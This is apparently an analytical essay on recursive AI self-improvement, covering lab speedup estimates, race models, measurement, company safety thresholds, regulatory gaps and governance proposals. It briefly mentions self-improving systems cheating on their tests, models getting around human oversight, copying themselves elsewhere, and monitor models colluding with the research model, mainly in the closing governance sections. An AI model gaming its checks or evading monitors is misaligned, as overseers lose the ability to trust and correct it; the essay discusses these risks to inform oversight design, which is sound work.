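Some researchers are trying to overcome the limits of these loops. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to generate many post-training tasks and record how agents carry them out. Developers can then train a model on those records, so that skill at post-training becomes part of the model instead of the scaffold. This could make the model itself better at making improvements, which a loop that changes only the code around the model can't do.

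Another obstacle is the cost of testing every change. Evaluating one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost the Darwin Gödel Machine's makers about $350. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) proposes that agents read one another's code and combine the parts that seem compatible, without using test scores to decide what to keep. That would make each round cheaper, but the agents would have to recognise good changes by reading the code. The cases of cheating are a reason to keep an outside test at the end.

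### An experiment that would show compounding

The hyperagent experiment compared two improvers, but researchers would need a longer series to look for compounding. They could save copies of a system's improver at the start and after 20, 40 and 60 rounds, then give each copy the same simple agent to improve. All four would have the same language model and budget, and a set of new tasks. If the later copies produced larger gains, the system would have become better at improving agents, and the results would show whether it was still getting better by round 60.

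This would be affordable. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine with a frozen improver cost about $10,000 on SWE-bench, so testing four improvers five times each would cost about $200,000, and far less on Polyglot. Repeated runs matter because one lucky discovery could make an improver look much better than it is. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger test, with 153 runs across 18 models, each using eight H200 chips for up to eight days.

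To demonstrate self-amplification, researchers would have to show that later improvers produce larger gains and also measure how much computing time it takes to produce each new improver. If each improvement of the same size takes less computing time than the last, the gains more than offset the rising difficulty. If each takes more, the system is still becoming a better improver, but self-improvement is slowing.

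A full test of self-improvement would let the system train its own model as well as edit its scaffold. Each generation would have to start from the same raw model and use the same amount of computing power, since otherwise gains from more computing power could be mistaken for better research. People would also have to keep the final tests where the system can't read or change them.

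## Whether a dedicated project could outrun the leading laboratories

A dedicated project could show that its gains compound and still fail to catch the leading laboratories, because the laboratories also use AI to improve AI. The most detailed public evidence of how much this helps them comes from Anthropic.

### How much faster the laboratories have become

In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, Chan and Huamani (2026) write that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the review, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR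 took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

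The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

Outsiders who look only at released models could explain the data as a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper trend. METR dated each unreleased model to when most employees could start using it.

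METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speedup. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be only about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that other factors mattered in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

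Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, the information most useful for judging whether the speedup will continue. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

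In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the confidential version put the speedup just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

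Cotra explains that if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, AI must be speeding up its researchers by much more than that. A model's ability depends on training compute as well as on research. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the researchers have to find software improvements perhaps two to three times as fast. They also need chips for their experiments. If chips and labour matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the researchers need an even larger speedup. Cotra estimates a speedup of about ten times, though she considers this very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 12 times, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

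Other figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster a company improves its models. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models. METR found that AI could not yet, entirely on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff saw "signs of life".

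Anthropic also says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that the increase still implies researchers get more than twice as much done. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

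OpenAI reports that it uses AI heavily and that the share of its research compute going to coding agents has risen 100-fold. The company says these agents help train, evaluate and secure its future models. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Google DeepMind's account is less consistent. In October 2026 it reported no significant speedup in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the laboratory's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The laboratory attributed the unusually good results of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and investment in the organisation. A few weeks later its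 chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements could be true if the change was very recent, or if Kavukcuoglu meant that AI helps with much of the work without raising the overall pace. The October report is better evidence because it gives measurements. It also suggests that one leading laboratory's speedup doesn't automatically extend to the others, so a dedicated project might find some of them easier to catch than Anthropic.

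### Money and chips

Recursive has raised $650 million, and in July 2026 it announced a $410 million agreement to run its research system on Amazon's cloud. Amazon describes the agreement as "multi-year" but doesn't give the number of years. If it lasts three, it pays for about $137 million of computing a year. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, roughly 37 times as much. Even if Recursive used the whole agreement in a single year, it would have about 8% of the computing budget OpenAI had for that work in 2024, and the leading laboratories have expanded a great deal since then.

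The gap in useful compute may be smaller, since Recursive can put all its chips into self-improvement while a laboratory also uses compute for safety research and for products such as image generators. Outsiders can't tell how much smaller. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment.

A dedicated project can also buy access to the laboratories' released models, but not to those they use only internally, so it gets some of the speedup that the laboratories' own researchers have.

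### How large a lead the project would need

An invented race shows what a shortage of chips means once AI does all the research. Suppose that the project and the laboratory both follow the growth equation, with the same λ and β, and that the project has a fraction s of the laboratory's compute. Having less compute multiplies the project's growth rate by s^λ. Having better software multiplies it by the size of the software lead, raised to the power λ − β. The two effects cancel out, and both sides grow equally fast, when

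software lead = (1/s)^(r/(r−1))

If the project has a tenth of the laboratory's compute and r is 2, for example, the exponent is 2 and the project needs software 100 times as good as the laboratory's. The table also shows the lead needed with a thirty-seventh of the compute, the ratio in the comparison between Recursive and OpenAI.

| r | Software lead needed with 1/10 of the compute | Software lead needed with 1/37 of the compute |
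|---|---|---|
| 1.386 (as in the 17-month example) | 3,900 times | 430,000 times |
| 1.9 (central estimate for language models) | 130 times | 2,000 times |
| 3 | 32 times | 225 times |

With software 3,900 times as good as the laboratory's and a tenth of the chips, the project could run 390 times as many AI researchers. It needs that many just to improve its software at the same rate, because it has already used up the ideas that the laboratory is still finding. With r at 3, ideas run out more slowly, and the project needs only about three times as many researchers as the laboratory.

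So in this model the project can't match the laboratory's growth until it is already well ahead. If the two start with equally good software and the laboratory's first doubling takes 4.5 months, the project's takes more than nine years when λ is 1.40. If λ is 0.5, so that adding researchers helps much less, the project starts at about a third of the laboratory's pace and still falls behind.

An r below 1 wouldn't help the project take the lead either. Progress would slow over time on both sides, and the side with fewer chips would end up with worse software.

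The equation leaves out the chips needed for experiments, and including them would make it even harder for the project to win. It also assumes that the project and the leading laboratories follow the same equation and that AI does all the research at both. The project is most likely to win if one of those assumptions is wrong.

### If the laboratory still depends on people

Suppose the project has automated all its research and the laboratory hasn't. They start with equally good software. The project's first doubling takes nine months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, as it would with r at 1.386 and λ at 1.40. The laboratory's software doubles every 4.5 months without speeding up. The project falls behind at first but overtakes the laboratory after about 33 months.

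Under the equation, a laboratory that instead doubles its software every 2.25 months delays being overtaken by only about five months. But by then the project would have to be doubling its software about every four days. If each doubling takes at least a month, because the project needs time to train and test the result, the project overtakes the laboratory after about 46 months.

The laboratory will probably keep advancing during that time. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which has doubled about every three months since 2024. If this continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that take a person several months.

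Both are extrapolations from short periods, and decisions that are hard to automate could delay either date by years. But a project that started at the end of 2026 would not overtake even the slower laboratory before late 2029. The example is also favorable to the project, which has full automation from the first day, something no dedicated project has come close to showing.

The leading laboratories may have no bottleneck for a dedicated project to exploit. Mowshowitz reads METR's report as finding nothing so far that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

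### If the project has a better method

A dedicated project might also find a research method with better returns, which is the kind of discovery Yudkowsky had in mind. Suppose AI does all the research on both sides. The laboratory's first doubling takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 76% as long as the last. The project's first doubling takes nine months, but each later one takes half as long as the last. The equation gives this halving if λ is 1.5 and β is 0.5, which makes r equal to 3.

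The project overtakes the laboratory after about 18 months, but only because the equation allows its software to double every six hours by then. If each doubling must take at least a month, the project never overtakes the laboratory. After about 17 months both sides are doubling once a month, and the laboratory's software stays about 12 times as good as the project's.

If the project's first doubling also took 4.5 months, the project would move ahead as soon as the second began. Better returns therefore help a project most when it starts out nearly as fast as the laboratory, for instance because its method needs few chips. A method that helps only after many rounds may come too late, since the laboratory can reach the minimum time per round first.

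This gives dedicated projects a reason to look for methods that work in small experiments. Recursive's records for training small models show that it can find improvements at that scale, but not that its returns are better than Anthropic's. To compare them, we would need to know the cost of each successive improvement at both companies, which neither has published.

### How long a project could keep its method

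A better method helps a project pull away only while the laboratories don't have it. Suppose the project automates its research first and its software doubles every month, while the laboratory's still doubles every four months. The project's relative lead then doubles about every 40 days. From an equal start, the project needs almost 16 months to build the 3,900-fold lead in the table, or less than seven months to build the 32-fold lead. If the laboratory copies the method and automates its research before then, its extra chips let it grow faster than the project.

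Sixteen months is a long time to keep a secret in this industry, because researchers move between employers. Recursive's founders include former research leaders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to Amazon's announcement. Such hires can give a new project much of what the laboratories know, but people can also leave the project and take its method to a laboratory. Even without giving details, a departing researcher can tell a new employer which approach worked and which ones to skip.

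Sakana AI plans to publish openly, and anyone can read how the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors work. Recursive has published its benchmark results, from which rivals can at least learn that such a system can beat records set by people. Recursive's work could also reach rivals through its partners. It plans to build infrastructure for automated research with Amazon, which could offer similar infrastructure to other customers unless their contract prevents it.

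Advances spread more slowly through open models, whose weights anyone can download. Chan and colleagues cite a finding from May 2026 that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones. They would be further behind the models that laboratories keep for internal use. A project that starts from an open model therefore begins several months behind, though it gets the result of an expensive training run for free.

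A delay of four months also matters more as progress speeds up. If software doubles in quality every 4.5 months, a follower four months behind has software about half as good as the leader's. If it doubles every month, the follower's software is one-sixteenth as good. Hanson and Christiano expect followers to stay close, but to do so during a takeoff, followers would have to copy advances faster than they do now.

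The leading laboratories can also keep secrets. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and its co-founder Sam McCandlish publicly made the same argument. The company had commercial reasons to withhold the details whether or not they would help rivals. But if Anthropic is right, even an outline of how a laboratory works would help other developers move faster, and so would an outline of a dedicated project's method.

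How easily an advance spreads depends on what it consists of. A researcher can explain a new training trick in a few minutes, but would find it much harder to pass on a huge store of experimental results or a set of tools that an AI has adapted to one another over thousands of rounds. A project whose gains are mostly such results and tools could keep its lead longer. The evidence from existing systems is mixed, since only one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's two improved scaffolds clearly helped a different model.

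Copying also helps the larger laboratory more. If a method makes each chip ten times as productive, a laboratory with ten times the project's chips gains ten times as much research from it. The project may still gain from being first, but it can't rely on keeping its lead unless copying the method takes much longer than making each improvement.

### Laboratories that amplify one another

If advances spread easily, the laboratories could also cross the self-amplification threshold together. Burtsev extends the reproduction number R to several laboratories that learn from one another through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs. The group can be above the threshold even if each laboratory alone has an R below 1.

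Suppose that a gain of 1 unit at either of two laboratories leads to a further 0.8 units at the same laboratory in the next round. Each laboratory's gains would fade if it worked alone. But if each unit gained also leads to 0.3 units at the other laboratory, 1 unit at the first leads to 1.1 units in total in the next round and 1.21 in the round after, and the total keeps growing by 10% a round.

For larger groups, Burtsev puts these numbers in a table with a row and a column for each laboratory. Each entry is the gain at one laboratory that results from a unit gain at another, after allowing for research having become harder. The group's reproduction number is the table's largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which gains multiply each round once their pattern has settled. In the example it is 1.1. If the laboratories shared less, so that a unit gain at one led to only 0.1 units at the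 other, it would be 0.9 and the gains would fade.

Advances have to flow in both directions for the two laboratories to cross the threshold. Suppose the second laboratory is a dedicated project that learns from the first but shares nothing. A gain of 1 unit at the first laboratory still leads to 0.3 units at the project, but the project's own gains no longer help the first laboratory. The total gain per round rises to 1.1 and then 1.12, falls to 1.09 in the third round, and keeps shrinking because the project's secrecy holds the two below the threshold.

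Secrecy would help a project more if it is above the threshold by itself, because sharing its gains would only strengthen its rivals. A project below the threshold may need other laboratories to use its ideas and produce new ones that it can learn from. If this exchange pushes them over the threshold as a group, the takeoff could have no single winner, and the companies with the most chips would be well placed to lead it.

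Burtsev simulated three versions of the industry. All three start from the earlier scenario in which feedback briefly rises above the threshold.

| Scenario | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories with strong internal feedback | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open laboratories that share a lot | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition with more research effort but uneven sharing | 9.0 | 4.5 |

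In the closed case, the leading laboratory starts exactly at the threshold and slowly moves away from the others. In the open case, every laboratory starts below the threshold, yet the group gets from human-level AI to superintelligence in less than half the time it takes in the closed case, with 20% less research effort and a longer delay between rounds. Global competition produces human-level AI first because it has the most research effort, but superintelligence then takes longer to reach than in the open case because ideas are exchanged more slowly.

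Burtsev chose the strength of feedback and sharing in each scenario for illustration, so the simulations can't show that real laboratories would progress faster by sharing more. Nobody has measured how much one laboratory's advances add to another's research. Anthropic's redactions suggest that it expects the effect to be large enough to matter, but Google DeepMind reported a steady pace in October, which suggests that Anthropic's speedup had not yet spread there.

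## Whether a crossing would be noticed, and which rules would apply

Outsiders can compare Anthropic's pace with Google DeepMind's only because both companies chose to publish figures. A dedicated project could pass the self-amplification threshold without publishing anything, and its own staff might not notice. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit with a research programme on self-improving AI, notes that there are "no agreed-upon signals" for when self-improving behaviour should lead to closer monitoring.

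### What an outsider would have to measure

An outsider would most need to know how much each gain speeds up the search for the next one, and how long each round of improvement takes. Companies rarely publish either. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that could help, ranging from benchmark scores to staff surveys. The table lists five that bear on self-amplification, and its last column gives another possible reason for a change in each metric.

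| Metric | What a rise or shift could mean | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed test score | Software is improving faster | A one-off discovery, or tuning for the test |
| Share of compute spent on running AI inside the company | AI is doing more of the research | Heavy use of AI on work that adds little |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Machines are replacing staff | Larger training runs or dearer chips |
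| How researchers divide their time | People are checking research instead of doing it | A reorganisation |
| List of actions AI may take without approval | People are leaving the loop | Looser rules for harmless tasks |

Suppose a company spends $40 million on research staff and $60 million on compute, and a year later spends the same on staff but $360 million on compute. Compute has risen from 60% to 90% of the budget. This could be because AI has automated some of the research, but if the extra $300 million paid for one large training run, AI may be doing no more of the research than before. Chan, Winter and colleagues want companies to report how they split research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, because estimates of the returns to research effort depend on that split.

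Chan, Padarath and colleagues think outsiders could start with public estimates of two metrics, the number of researchers and the distribution of compute. Measuring most of the other metrics requires the company's help. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive ones confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. However, a total could easily hide one small project that was advancing much faster than the rest.

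Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, both for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from automatically checked answers. A company can measure these times with a calendar, which is much easier than measuring intelligence. But the regulator also needs to know how much each generation improves the system. Suppose generations shorten from 90 days to 45 and then 22. Progress is speeding up sharply if each one makes the system 20% better, but the monthly rate has hardly changed if the gains shrink from 20% to 10% and then 5%.

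Regulators also have to distinguish self-improvement from ordinary software development. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, approaches this partly by asking which system configurations call for stronger safeguards. A Chinese article, Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), gives a five-step test. The system must find its own weaknesses, propose a new method, build the new version, and judge independently whether that version is better and safe. The new version must then repeat the process with less human help each time.

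According to the article, no public system had achieved full self-improvement by this test as of July 2026. AlphaEvolve relies on people to define success, and hyperagents don't retrain the model inside them. But the test only detects whether the loop is closed, not whether it amplifies itself, and either can occur without the other.

### How a benchmark curve can mislead

A benchmark curve can suggest an explosion when none is happening. Suppose a model fails one task in 10, its successor one in 100, and the next one in 1,000. The average number of tasks between failures rises tenfold each time, and would become infinite if the failures stopped. But the share of tasks these same models complete correctly rises only from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%.

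METR's time horizon is a widely used measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. Ord points out that it could in theory become infinite once a model was perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test, even if the model still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning. Scores can also rise because test questions have leaked into the training data.

It is just as easy to miss a real improvement, because once a model gets nearly everything on a test right, a better one can't score much higher. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the ceiling of all Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Most benchmarks of AI research also concentrate on software engineering, so they might not detect that a system had become much better at choosing ideas.

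Efficiency gains may not show up in test scores. A company that cuts the cost of running its AI researcher to a tenth can run ten times as many copies for the same money, but each copy gets the same score as before.

Even a good measure might give a late warning. In the earlier example where progress became ten times faster after 17 months, suppose a regulator received quarterly reports on how much the company's software had improved.

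| Month of report | Improvement since the last report, if progress is steady | Improvement since the last report, if progress is accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.59 times | 1.55 times |
| 6 | 1.59 times | 1.70 times |
| 9 | 1.59 times | 1.96 times |
| 12 | 1.59 times | 2.50 times |
| 15 | 1.59 times | 4.20 times |

If each figure could be 25% too high or too low, the first three reports would be consistent with steady progress, and only the fourth would rule it out. By then progress would be 2.7 times as fast as at the start, and the regulator would have about five months before it reached ten times the starting speed.

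Real measurements are less precise. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could not narrow its estimate of the speedup very far. Salvaggio is also concerned that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic commissioned the assessment. The report appeared in the month Anthropic was due to go public. METR took no payment, but a company preparing to sell shares has reasons to welcome a finding that it is moving fast.

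### The companies' own thresholds

Each of the leading laboratories has written down a level of automated research that would call for stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. A model can meet the threshold in either of two ways.

The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is the doubling in the rate of progress described earlier. In the policy's example, a year of ordinary progress combines three times the compute with three times the efficiency, for a ninefold increase. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase. The threshold also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration, which makes it closer to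 self-amplification than the doubling alone would.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer assigned to each of them would have in 2024. It is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. At the critical level, OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. GPT-6 is probably below the critical level, since it still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks.

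Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of 2025 also has two levels. The company reaches the first when its use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate, and the second when AI could do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a competitive cost. The framework treats misuse of a model this capable as a central danger, so it calls for stronger protection against theft. In October 2026 the company reported a steady pace of progress, which suggests it had not reached the first level.

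If AI doubled a company's pace, the company could meet Anthropic's threshold while remaining far below OpenAI's, which requires a fivefold increase.

### What Anthropic did when it met its threshold

Anthropic has declared its threshold met. In a share-sale filing of 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the safety report for its new Mythos 5.2 model, Anthropic had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts acceleration the company expects as well as what it has already seen.

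Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic declared the threshold met less than nine months after this change.

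The current policy includes plans for this level. Anthropic intends to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble from staff or the AI systems. It also plans ambitious security projects, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and public risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It recommends that the industry adopt controls strong enough to stop even a company's chief executive from getting around the rules on internal use.

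On 30 November Anthropic went further than its policy required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. The company also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes this pause as a way to let safety measures keep up with development.

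A release pause does little to slow self-improvement, since a company can keep using an unreleased model in its own research. The training delay affects self-improvement more directly, but the effect may be small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

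A six-week delay to one run would plausibly delay overall progress by much less than six weeks, because researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a run that starts six weeks late can use methods about 26% more efficient. Rivals also keep working. The exact overall delay is uncertain because the forecast depends on a model of AI progress, but there is good reason to expect it to be short.

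Under another of Amodei's measures, Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. This could matter more later if the loop speeds up, since the wait adds about 16% to a three-month turn but almost half to a one-month turn. It limits how quickly one frontier model can help build the next, though staff can still use older models and improve their scaffolds during the two weeks.

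Anthropic may soon add to these measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a policy proposal on the pace of research, separate from the safeguards for individual models. For now, Anthropic can end or extend its delay as it chooses, and other companies don't have to match it.

### What the law requires of internal research

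California and New York regulate some internal use. Their laws put the main duties on large developers, which California defines as companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's amended law, due to take effect in January 2027, uses much the same thresholds.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the two laws with European and proposed federal rules as they stood in January 2026. In both states, a large developer must explain how it assesses catastrophic risk from its internal use of AI, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review those assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, and send the state a confidential summary of the risks every quarter.

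New York requires large developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. In both states the deadline is 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also requires large developers to register, which California does not. California protects employees who report safety concerns, but New York's law has no equivalent protection.

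Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these rules. The first is in their coverage, since neither state defines "extensively". A company that moves gradually from trying out a research agent to depending on it may therefore never reach a clear point at which the duty begins.

The second gap is that internal systems can change continuously. A loop that trains a new version each week goes through 13 versions between quarterly reports, and an agent that edits its scaffold every half hour makes more than 4,000 changes in the same period. Companies decide which changes are large enough to disclose, and each of these changes might look minor on its own, even though 70 successive improvements of 1% would double a system's performance.

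The third gap is that regulators receive summaries, not the underlying test results, and neither state has an independent way to verify the summaries. Customers and researchers may notice problems with a product that a company sells, but if a system stays inside the company, outsiders won't learn of problems unless an employee speaks up or something goes badly wrong.

The European Union's AI Act may also cover internal use, because a company can put a system into service for its own purposes. Kwon and Casper don't think the exemption for scientific research should cover work on a commercial model. The accompanying code of practice requires signatories to assess serious risks throughout a model's life and to update their assessments when, for example, they give the model new tools. But the companies decide whether a change is significant. For a model that never reaches the market, regulators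 mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures, not a detailed report on the model.

A proposed US federal law has a different weakness. It would let officials demand code, training data and model weights, but would ban only the release of a model that broke the rules. Officials would also have to know which companies to ask. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because officials need information to show that the law applies before they can use the law to get that information.

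The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Those standards will probably determine how closely the auditors look at internal research.

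### A 30-person company

Suppose a 30-person company in San Francisco starts with an open model and builds a system to improve it. The system rewrites its scaffold every half hour and retrains its model every week. The company rents 500 advanced chips for a year, which costs about $9 million at $2 an hour each. It sells nothing and shares no version of the system with outsiders.

Even if the company used all those chips on one training run, it would perform roughly 6 × 10^24 operations, about one-sixteenth of California's limit. None of the rules above would give outsiders a reliable view of the company's work.

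| Rule | Does it reach the company? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratories' safety policies | No | Each policy covers only the company that adopted it |
| California's SB 53 | No | Too little compute and revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Too little compute and revenue, and no work in the state |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | No, unless it operates in the EU | It works in California and offers nothing in Europe |
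| White House accord | No | It is not one of the six companies |
| Anthropic's conditions for using Claude | Only if it uses Claude | The conditions are part of a private contract |

Even if the open model took more than 10^26 operations to train, the company would probably not fall under California's law, which counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has used, or plans to use, that much compute itself. The company's own total would also grow slowly. To reach 10^26 operations within a year, it would need to train one model on about 8,000 chips. A loop that changed only the scaffold could run for years without adding anything to the model's training compute.

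If the company moved to Paris, using its system internally could count as putting it into service under EU law. But the EU reserves its strictest duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model, but only if it knows that the model exists.

Anthropic's private restrictions might have more effect than any of these laws. According to the company's report on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which Willison quotes, it has made Claude less effective at requests about developing frontier language models, such as those about systems for pretraining or for training across many chips. Anthropic's terms also forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. The 30-person company could avoid these restrictions by using only open models, and an agent that asked Claude to improve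 a file search might not trigger them.

The company may never pose a danger, since its system may well level off. But the amount of training compute is a poor guide to whether the system will level off.

### Rules that would reach it

A government could base the rules on what a company does instead of how much compute it uses. Developers might have to register once their system tests and adopts changes to itself, or to its successor, without a person approving each one. This rule would cover the 30-person company from its first day. It would also cover Karpathy's two-day experiment and many programmers who let agents tune their own tools, so the government would receive a huge number of registrations for harmless work.

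Adding a minimum level of research ability, as Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest for reporting duties, would reduce that number. But a company could stay below the minimum by testing its model with a poor scaffold, which cut one model's PostTrainBench score by more than half. A company could also pay someone to click "approve" on every change. Inspectors could detect this from complete logs, since 200 approvals in an hour leave 18 seconds for each, but they would have to know that the logs were genuine.

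The Huxiu article proposes five grades of oversight. Ordinary AI assistance would need no special permission. A system that optimises towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs. One that forms its own hypotheses and changes its own structure would need outside tests and limits on its resources. A system that does most of the research would need a licence and continuous audits. At the highest grade, the rules would ban unsupervised work on full self-improvement and require an international assessment of every experiment.

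The 30-person company would probably start in the third grade and need a licence once its system did most of the research. It could delay needing one by reserving a few tasks for people, and it might be hard to prove that the system was doing most of the work. Claude, for example, writes most of Anthropic's code, but Anthropic estimates that Claude leads only about a quarter of its research and development. Licences would also favour large companies, because an audit costing $1 million a year would be a minor expense for Anthropic but would equal more than a tenth of the small company's computing bill.

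Two of the article's ideas could work without the full licensing system. One is to prevent the same system from doing all three of proposing a change, making it and judging the result, which would make cheating on tests harder. The other is compulsory liability insurance that rises with the grade. This would make a small company pay for some of the risk it imposes on others, but an insurer would have to price a disaster whose probability nobody knows.

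Isolated test sites deal with a narrower danger, that a system could copy itself elsewhere or attack other computers. To prevent this, Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest running some tests and uses of automated researchers on networks with no outside connection. Inspectors can check a physical connection more easily than an AI's intentions. But researchers would lose quick access to online software and data, and rented cloud servers normally depend on a network. The 30-person company might need a site that a government or cloud provider ran for several customers.

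Isolation also doesn't slow self-improvement if the system has enough chips. Its owners will eventually want to take the improved model out, so someone still has to decide whether that is safe. A company could also run its approved experiments at the isolated site while running others on ordinary servers.

Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, propose a way to require human approval without making people read every edit. The research model could act only through a gateway, ordinary software that would record each action and could stop it. Before each project, researchers would sort the expected actions by risk. Routine actions could run at full speed. Hard-to-reverse changes, such as those to the training process or the tests, would need a written case and human approval, as would each successor model.

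One monitoring model would check each of the research model's actions before it happened. Both models would come from the same provider, so the monitor might share the research model's blind spots or cooperate with it. A second monitor from another provider would therefore have to approve every non-routine action and would check a sample of the routine ones. Either monitor could freeze the work, but only a person on an outside panel could restart it.

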